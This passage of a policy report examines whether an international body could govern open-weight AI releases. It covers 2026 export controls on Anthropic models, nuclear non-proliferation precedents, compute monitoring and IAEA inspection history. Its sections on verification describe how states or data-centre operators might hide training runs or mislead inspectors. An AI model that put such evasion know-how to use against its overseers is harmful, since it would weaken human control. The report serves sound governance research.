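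In late June the US government restored access to Mythos 5 first for a select group of American companies and government agencies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore general access the next day. An opinion piece in Mint, *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, complained that the order had treated a bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Nairobi alike, and that Indian institutions had lost the models on the orders of a government they did not answer to.

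Sridhar Vembu, a former chief executive of the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to switch to smaller Indian and Chinese open models, according to Hindustan Times' *'This is big'*. Open weights protect an importer from losing a model it already has, but they don't give it the best one. A bank with its own copy of a model would have kept working through June, though no open-weight model then matched Mythos at finding flaws in software.

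Four months later, access to Chinese models looked less secure too. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export licences for advanced AI technology, which could cover future open-weight models. In The Indian Express, a fellow at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, wrote that Indian developers could keep fine-tuning the versions of Qwen and DeepSeek that are already public, but that Beijing could slow or stop the release of later ones. The fellow suggested that companies and governments in India, Europe and the Gulf form a consortium to build their own open models, and that Indian developers make their products easy to move from one model to another.

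Indian businesses also cannot be sure whether foreign cloud companies will be able to host new Chinese models promptly, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The ministry promised to clear open-source technology immediately, but an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what that would mean in practice. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, in The Straits Times, argues that a real cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

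The American order ended the use of a closed model within hours, whereas a Chinese refusal would leave importers' existing services running on models that slowly went out of date. Companies can cause this slower kind of shortage without a government order. Meta said its Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release in its current form, and consensusdrift reports that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach to Qwen.

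Importers can limit both risks by using suppliers in several countries. That would not protect them from a world agency, whose refusal would apply to every supplier at once. An importer that fears being cut off by a foreign power therefore has good reason to distrust such an agency, unless it has a say in how the agency uses its power.

### Harm from a release a country did not choose

Cyberattacks on Costa Rica in 2022 showed how badly a country can be hurt when it puts public services online before it can defend them. In April a criminal group called Conti attacked the finance ministry and other agencies, and in May the president declared a national emergency. At the end of that month a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and staff had to shut down the digital medical records. The following March, the United States promised $25 million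 for Costa Rica's cyber defence. These attackers were skilled and didn't need an advanced AI model, but a model that helped less skilled groups carry out similar attacks would put more countries at risk.

Poor countries might be even more exposed to a biological attack, because they would probably wait longest for a vaccine. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

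The cyber risk is probably worst in countries that have digitised quickly. It does not simply rise with poverty, because some poor countries have fewer computer systems to attack. In April 2026, India's finance minister told banks to strengthen their defences against AI-linked threats, amid concern about an earlier version of Mythos. Two months later, Indian companies complained that they had lost access to its successor. Both worries were reasonable, since banks and thieves can use the same model to find weaknesses in a bank's systems.

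Whether a country that imports AI models should want a release blocked depends partly on what it already has. Suppose its clinics use last year's open-weight model. If a new release is delayed by 90 days, the country loses three months' use of a somewhat better model. It loses much more under a permanent ban, especially if later models are banned too. It gains from the delay only if it can repair its hospital systems in the meantime. If it has nobody to do the work, the delay only postpones an attack on those systems.

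So far, fear of such attacks has played little part in importers' policies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo based partly on a workshop held five days after the American order, finds that middle powers and emerging economies worry mainly about dependence, the extraction of value from their economies and the power of a few companies. The order concerned a possible danger, but people abroad reacted mainly to learning that Washington had a "kill switch". According to the memo, these priorities could change if widely available models begin to cause serious harm across borders.

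### What nuclear importers were promised

Governments once made a bargain of this kind over nuclear technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections by the IAEA. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It also commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The countries with nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

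Some of this help arrived. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme trains specialists and supplies equipment for cancer treatment, farming and water management. In the 1990s it helped rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilised with radiation. But the programme relies mainly on voluntary contributions, while members must pay towards inspections through the agency's regular budget. Developing countries have long asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable".

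Exporters also kept control of what they sold. In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The main exporters began to meet privately in London the next year, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published common rules for nuclear sales in 1978. Importers had no vote on these rules, and the group tightened them several times. Since 1992 most buyers have had to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities, and in 2011 the group added conditions for technology that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

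Countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, most of them developing, have complained at Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conferences about "undue restrictions" on peaceful exports. They argue that export rules should come from treaties open to all countries. Suppliers reply that the Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy depends on a country keeping its commitments under the treaty, and that it doesn't oblige any country to sell a particular item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has admitted some former critics and outsiders, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa.

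The suppliers' case became harder to make in 2008, when the group exempted India from its main condition under strong American pressure, even though India still had not joined the NPT. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspections could see that India had received better terms than many of them because it had a large market and American support.

For AI, the equivalent would be a club in which countries with advanced models decided among themselves which weights other countries could have. Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council that comes close to this, since only the United States and China would vote.

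One later nuclear arrangement gives importers a stronger guarantee. Since 2019 the IAEA has stored uranium fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The agency owns the fuel, and a country that meets conditions set in advance can buy it without the consent of the government that cut off its supply.

### What developing countries have asked for

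At the United Nations, developing countries have asked mainly for a share of the technology. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI. In their AI strategy that year, African Union members asked for local data, computing and models that work in African languages. At a 2025 summit in Kigali, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI.

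They have some forums in which to pursue these requests, but none of those forums can approve or stop a release.

| Forum | What it offers developing countries | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assessments by 40 independent experts from many countries | Reports that avoid policy instructions |
| UN Global Dialogue | A seat for every UN member, whatever its AI industry | Discussion only |
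| India summit, February 2026 | A charter on spreading access to AI resources | Voluntary commitments |
| African Union | A common strategy and negotiating position | Members must pass their own laws |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Training, shared technical standards and support for open source | No announced power over developers |

The UN General Assembly set up the UN panel and dialogue in an August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The India summit was the first in the series of global AI summits to be held in a developing country. India used it to promote wider access to AI and to launch four models of its own. More than 80 governments endorsed the closing declaration.

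The newest forum is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Nine more signed later. In November, China became the first to ratify the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes's *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

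Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the new organization as an answer to the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

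WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help systems work together and support open source, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body for former Soviet countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), calls it an independent organisation that will promote global governance of AI. Neither account mentions voting rules or a power to license models. Members might gain training and a voice in standards, but China, the host, is also home to many of the companies whose open models they use. If Beijing withheld a model, WAICO would have no announced way to make it reconsider.

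### What a fair bargain would contain

Developing countries have asked for access, money and a voice. An arbiter that could only block releases would offer them little of this. A fair agreement would have to include compensation for accepting that some models stay private, and protection when others are released.

Developing countries would first get a vote in return, but no voting rule can stop the countries that develop frontier models both from blocking useful releases and from allowing dangerous ones. Suppose the arbiter has a council of 15, with five seats for developer countries and ten for the rest, most of them importers. It can block a release only if at least three of the five and six of the ten agree. The five could not then keep a useful free model from everyone else, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group can with nuclear exports. But three of them could let a dangerous release go ahead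 even if all ten other countries wanted to stop it. If a majority of either group were enough to block a release, the ten could protect themselves, but three developer countries could also block a useful model to protect their closed-model companies from competition.

C would also need to understand what it was voting on. Without its own testers, it would have to trust A's figures or B's, so the arbiter would need a technical staff that worked for all members. C might still sell its vote for a loan or a data centre. A secret ballot would make that harder, but it would also prevent C's citizens from seeing how their country voted.

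Guaranteed access is harder to arrange than votes. If the international body blocked a release, hospitals, universities and security teams in importing countries should still be able to use the model. The body could give each importing government a copy of the weights so that nobody could cut off its access, but any copy might leak, and a single leak would undo the block. If 50 governments held copies and each copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40% (1 − 0.99^50).

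The arbiter could instead place the weights in three regional data centres and let approved users reach them through a service. At the same error rate, the chance of a leak would fall to about 3% a year. But C would again depend on someone else's computers, and a contract would not be enough to protect it. Anthropic had contracts with its Indian customers but disabled the models the same day it received the order. The arbiter would have to hold the copies itself, as the IAEA holds the fuel in Kazakhstan, and each host country would have to promise by treaty not to interfere. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the version on deposit, because the developer's government could still forbid the developer to supply the next one.

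C would also need computing power. At the prices used earlier, a fund of $30 million a year could pay for about 3,400 projects the size of the Swahili one. The same sum would run only about 140 eight-chip servers around the clock, which might serve a few large hospital systems, so most of the money would have to be spent on running models. Richer members should pay by a fixed formula, since the IAEA's experience suggests that voluntary funds leave recipients asking for more predictable help.

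Help with defence would have to come before a release. American aid to Costa Rica came almost a year after the attacks began. When A gave notice of a model judged risky in tests by A or B, the fund could send engineers to C's hospitals and power companies, and the waiting period could depend partly on how long the most urgent repairs took. But repairs in poor countries can take years, and A would not let the slowest country hold up its developers indefinitely. A fixed limit, perhaps six months, would leave some countries unprepared.

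The Stanford FSI memo discusses a similar exchange, in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier models and importers would make safety and security commitments. The memo suggests that few governments would trust an American guarantee, and that the exchange would probably work best for countries with something to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. Countries without such assets would have little leverage. They could try to negotiate as a group through the African Union or the UN, but India might do better alone, as it did with the nuclear suppliers.

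C also has the simpler option of staying out of the bargain and downloading strong models, as long as companies in A or China keep publishing them. Joining would mean giving up some of those models in return for promises. Nuclear importers had no such choice, because reactors can't be downloaded. C would have more reason to sign if the supply of open models shrank, or if criminals used one to shut down its hospitals.

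## Whether an international body could detect and stop a release

Any bargain with developing countries would be worth little if the international body could not learn of a dangerous release in time to prevent it. The body could probably detect the training of a very large model if it had access to data centres. But it could stop the release of the finished weights only with the help of the developer's own government.

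| Stage | What an outside body could observe | What it could stop | Whose cooperation it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and large data centres | New sales to a country or company | Chip companies and the countries where they operate |
| Training | Chips in use, electricity and network traffic | A large run while it is under way | The data centre's operator and its government |
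| Testing | Results that others choose to share | Nothing directly | The developer and its government |
| Publication | The files, once they are online | The upload, if an order comes first | The developer's government |
| Hosting | Public catalogues and commercial services | Downloads and services at firms that obey | Hosts, cloud companies and their governments |
| Private use | Very little | Almost nothing | Everyone who holds a copy |

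### Why chips are easier to watch than files

The developer in the disputed release would need about 25,600 H100 chips to complete its training run of 2×10^26 FLOP in three months, at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 36 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Suppliers, power companies and hundreds of employees would know about a project of that size.

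Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find the chips, governments can refuse to supply them, and both can estimate how many operations a cluster performs. Chips are also easier to track and restrict because a few companies design the most advanced ones and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and looking for existing ones through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and intelligence work. Cutting off supply would mainly affect future models, since chips already installed would keep working.

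Weights are much harder to watch. A model with a trillion weights compresses to about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could upload it in a little over an hour, and the transfer would look much like any other large upload.

An international body would do best to learn about a model during training, when it might have months to contact the developer and its government. It still wouldn't know whether the developer meant to publish the weights, because companies train open-weight and closed models the same way.

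### What inspectors could verify now

Inspectors would have to check that a country's declarations were correct, meaning they accurately described what the declared chips were doing, and complete, meaning they left no chips out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes this distinction partly from the IAEA's checks on nuclear material and proposes six layers of verification for AI.

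*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count 25,000 chips in a building without learning what those chips had computed the month before. Miles Brundage and others, whose work the paper cites, describe a stricter regime with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but they do not consider it feasible yet.

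Researchers are developing ways to check what chips do between inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Both sides need to trust the record, since the inspected country may suspect the inspectors of spying and they may suspect it of tampering. The device exists only as a schematic design. It would provide evidence of how the chips were used, but officials would still have to decide whether the rules allowed that use.

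Inspectors could also monitor electricity, because a chip's power use can vary with the kind of work it does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings it cites include training hidden inside supposedly ordinary service to users. This is a sensible test, because a country that broke the rules would probably declare some innocent use for its chips. But a method that works on one type of chip under controlled conditions might not work in a large data centre whose operator wants to mislead inspectors.

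Scher and colleagues' *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries. It proposes first checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The core difficulties it lists include training spread across many sites and identifying what a chip is doing when its owner is trying to deceive.

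That check would help enforce a limit on training. It would help much less with a rule on releases, because inspectors could account for every operation in a training run and still not know what the finished model could do.

### How a compute threshold ages

Compute thresholds let inspectors count operations instead of judging capabilities, but any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, about what 12,800 H100s can perform in three months.

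| Efficiency gain per year | Training needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in three months | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1×10^25 FLOP | About 1,400 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8×10^24 FLOP | About 360 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | About 4 | 1.1 years |

After two years at the slowest of these rates, the developer would still need a substantial cluster, which inspectors would have to find. At the fastest rate, it would need fewer than the 16 chips that the ISIA treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored.

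Published estimates of the annual gain in efficiency range from 3 to 60 times, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). A 2024 study it cites, by Anson Ho and others, found that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, or an annual gain of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. For example, some include gains from better data and extra training after the main run, while others don't. The sixfold rate is an illustration from within the published range, not a best estimate.

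Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took much more computation to train than Kimi K2.5, though the two models have similar scores and came out about half a year apart. Better methods probably explain only part of this gap, because Epoch's estimates are uncertain and xAI, which made Grok 4, may have used its chips inefficiently.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, weakens thresholds further because the developer benefits from computation someone else has already done. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a model with 70 billion weights on 50 billion tokens written by the disputed model would take about 2×10^22 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the original run. The new model would also need its own initial training and would probably remain weaker than the disputed model, so distillation does more to help other developers catch up than to advance the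 most capable models.

A company that runs a closed model can try to prevent distillation by suspending users, but a company that has published its weights cannot suspend the people who downloaded them. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*.

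Users can also improve a model's results by using more computation after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk", can produce frontier-level results if it makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The two institutes' hacking tests described earlier showed how much repeated attempts can raise a model's score.

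Governments can lower a threshold as methods improve. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. The paper also suggests using capability tests to reset thresholds over time. Miotti's treaty would have members review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a threshold can be six times too high just before an annual review. With a review every two months, it would be at most about 35% too high. But each reduction brings more developers under the rule, eventually including universities and small companies.

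A limit on large training runs would not stop the ageing either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on computation would dramatically slow the search for better methods. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some research directly, with interviews and whistleblowers to check that scientists comply. A body created only to judge releases would struggle to justify that much control over research.

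China's draft export rules would cover certain models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, as Shivam reported. They would also cover some models that rank among the world's top 10 on measures including performance and usage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The ranking test adjusts automatically as the field improves, but it is a poor measure of danger because a model can fall to eleventh place without becoming any safer.

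### Between training and upload

An international body would have much less to observe once training ends, because testing a model needs far fewer chips than training it and can look like ordinary use. The body would see the test results only if the developer or its government shared them, and a bad result would not stop the release unless that government ordered the developer to wait.

A government can require notice before an export. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the technologies on the draft list before making them, even though the list was not final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export catalogue. The duty covers several kinds of transfer, including licensing technology abroad, and applies to exports that have begun but are not complete. But ChinaTalk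 notes that it is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model than as exporting a metal ingot. A company might reasonably ask whether it has to register weights that it offers to everyone under a public licence.

With access to a register like this, an international body could learn about a release before the upload, but it would depend on Beijing to share the entries and enforce the duty. In the disputed release, B knows the date because the developer has chosen to publish in 30 days and the governments are already discussing it. If a developer told nobody, B might discover the release only when everyone else did.

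### Hosts, cloud companies and commercial users

Tech Policy Press observed in June 2026 that American export rules have so far left open weights largely alone, partly because governments can't practically contain them after publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

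The June order against Anthropic, which Khawam describes, relied on an unusually strong chokepoint, because the government needed to contact only one company to shut off both models. No single company can switch off an open-weight model, so a government has to identify the firms most users depend on and deal with each of them.

Hugging Face is the obvious place for an international body to start if it wants to stop a release. Nvidia says that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over three million models. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as reported in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). If Hugging Face removed a model, many users would no longer find it, and software set up to fetch it from the site would stop working, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their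 copies.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put the main catalogue of open models and most of the market for the chips that run them under one company. Fortune (2026) notes that people who download models usually run them on Nvidia hardware, on their own premises or in the cloud. Several analysts thought the deal would give Nvidia control over an important distribution channel, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that the deal would spread AI more widely and help avoid too much concentration of power.

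This concentration would be convenient for a regulator, but of limited use. Nvidia could remove a file from Hugging Face, but it can't normally see which models customers run on chips they have bought. It also has a financial reason to keep open models widely available. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, and MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will be central to antitrust reviews of the deal. Even if Nvidia made a binding promise to accept all lawful models, governments could still decide which models were lawful.

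The international body could not give Nvidia orders unless the United States agreed to enforce them. Chinese developers also publish through Alibaba's platform, ModelScope, so removing a model from both Nvidia's site and ModelScope would require cooperation from the US and Chinese governments.

Modified versions would complicate any removal order. Alibaba's Qwen models are the starting point for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If a government banned a Qwen model, it would have to decide whether the ban covered a version retrained for translation, and who should check thousands of similar cases.

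Cloud companies matter most for the largest models, since few users own the servers needed to run them. A cloud company knows which models it offers as a service and can withdraw one if a government orders it to. It usually knows less about models that customers install privately on rented servers. The company can see who is paying and how many chips they use, but checking every customer's files would expose medical records, business secrets and other confidential data.

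The developer's government could also restrict hosting abroad. The Straits Times reported that China's draft would treat deploying a covered model overseas as exporting technology, though a Chinese company using its own foreign servers might get a licence automatically. Such a rule could affect agreements between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies, but it would be much harder to apply to a host that had downloaded public weights and had no agreement with the developer.

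Commercial users are easier to influence than anonymous ones because they have lawyers, auditors and customers to satisfy. National Law Review warns American businesses covered by export controls that they can risk violations through how they interact with a Chinese model. Many companies would probably switch models to avoid a legal dispute, but criminals planning an attack would have little reason to do so.

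### Delay, commercial limits and a complete block

An international body could try to delay a release, limit commercial use of the model or prevent all access to it. A delay is the most realistic aim if the developer's government cooperates. Before publication, that government knows which company to contact and can order it to wait while outside institutes test the model and companies repair their systems. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months on cyber tasks, so a 90-day delay would give defenders about nine months to prepare instead of six. The benefit shrinks if another developer publishes a similar model in the meantime, so a delay in one country works best when other countries are willing to hold back comparable releases.

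Orders to hosts, cloud companies and businesses could limit commercial use of a model after its weights are published. Suppose 20 hosts serve 95% of a model's users, while the other 5% run their own copies. Orders to all 20 would end most use of the model. But if the criminals who threaten B's hospitals are among the other 5%, the hospitals would lose a useful tool and be no safer from attack.

These limits make more sense when the harm comes from ordinary companies' products. They could also discourage later releases by reducing what a developer earns from services connected to its model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives the weights away and sells the technology around them. A developer that published for prestige or research would have less income to lose.

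An international body could completely block a release only while the developer still controlled every copy of the weights. The developer's government would have to stop the release, and the developer would have to protect the weights from theft for as long as the block lasted. Once the public had copies, enforcing the block would mean searching private computers around the world, which the proposals for monitoring data centres do not cover.

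Controls on chips could still keep some people from running the largest models, but that protection would weaken as smaller models became more capable. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Controls on who can run such a model would probably fail sooner, because running a model takes far less computation than training it.

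## What the record of the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate shows

Many plans for monitoring AI borrow from arms inspection. The IAEA has checked nuclear plants for more than 60 years, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has checked chemical stockpiles and factories since 1997. Both have caught governments breaking the rules. But their methods depend on counting physical material, and both rely on other governments to act on what they find.

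### What IAEA inspectors count

The IAEA's safeguards are a system of declarations, accounting and inspection. A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The country accepts safeguards on all such material in peaceful use under *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the IAEA's model for these arrangements. The only purpose of the safeguards is to check that none of the material goes into nuclear weapons or other explosive devices.

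To account for nuclear material, inspectors take what a plant held at the start of the year, add what it received, subtract what it shipped and compare the result with what they measure. For example, a plant that began with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 101 kg, they have to find out whether measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft explains the missing 9 kg. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

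Losing 9 kg of plutonium would be serious because the IAEA treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity". The agency's glossary, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines this as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The amount allows for losses during manufacture, so a bomb could contain less. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

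The method is less precise at large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

The IAEA also sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice a loss of nuclear material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the target cautiously assumes the country has already built and tested everything else it needs for a weapon. The target therefore roughly matches the time it would take to turn the missing material into weapon parts. The agency has aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month and a loss of low-enriched uranium within about a year.

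If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offender to remedy the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help. A binding Security Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

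The IAEA does not license weapons, exports or scientific publications. Governments decide what their companies may sell, and a country needs no permission from the agency to build a reactor, though it must give the agency the design. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about 1,000 weapons by the agency's measure. This breaks no rule, because Japan has declared the material and lets inspectors check it.

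The rules are much looser for the five countries that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They volunteer plants for inspection, the IAEA selects some of them, and the agreements allow the countries to withdraw material from inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so inspectors there check only particular plants and materials.

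### From supplied material to whole countries

The IAEA began as a way to share nuclear technology. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and its Statute took effect in July 1957. The Statute, published in the United Nations treaty series, requires the agency to control the nuclear material it receives so that others use it only for peaceful purposes. Countries accepted inspection in return for help, and the agency had no right to inspect what they built on their own. Belfield notes that the agency's first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

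A country with enough money and expertise could avoid these controls by building its own plants. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

The NPT closed much of this gap in 1970 by requiring its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In exchange they got the promises of peaceful technology and disarmament described earlier.

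Negotiators then had to decide how much access inspectors would have. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets while the nuclear powers' companies escaped inspection. The model agreement that the IAEA published in its current form in 1972 therefore limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. The United States and Britain also offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it thought a country's information was inadequate, but for the next two decades it concentrated on checking whether declared material was still in place.

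### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq showed how a country could pass these inspections and still try to build a bomb. It joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on undeclared ways to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings on the same site.

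The programme became known only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to accept searches anywhere. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired in the air. In September they seized documents on the design of a weapon. They then destroyed the main facilities, and by early 1994 they had removed the last of the weapons-usable uranium.

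After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel that inspectors had already counted. The next inspection would probably have revealed the loss, though perhaps not in time to prevent a bomb.

The inspectors proved more reliable than their critics once they had broad powers. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States invaded two weeks later, and its own investigators eventually concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

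The main reform was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must also tell the IAEA about uranium mines, certain research and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The protocol helped to expose secret work in South Korea. Soon after bringing it into force in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched a very small amount of uranium four years earlier without telling the agency.

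The IAEA then began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole, which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe as one of the main stages in the growth of safeguards. By the end of 2019, it had designed safeguards on this basis for 131 countries, which held 97% of the material under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements (IAEA, 2020). But the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 countries have brought it into force, Iran has not.

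### What inspectors found in North Korea and Iran

In North Korea, inspectors detected the problem early. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken that year suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and might be hiding more plutonium. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT.

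The Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea stopped producing plutonium only under a 1994 deal with the United States, which gave it fuel oil and the promise of two reactors in return. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

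IAEA inspectors had warned the world about North Korea more than 13 years before its first nuclear test. The freeze on its plutonium production probably delayed the weapon, but governments did not find a lasting way to stop it. The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and monitors it from outside.

Iran's case has lasted even longer. In 2002 an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council told Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment and more inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

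On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

Until then, the agency had known a lot about Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its director general, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. A significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium at that enrichment level (25 ÷ 0.6), so Iran had enough for about ten weapons if it enriched the material further. A year later, the agency could not give the size or location of the stockpile. It had recently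 inspected the Bushehr power plant but none of Iran's other declared facilities.

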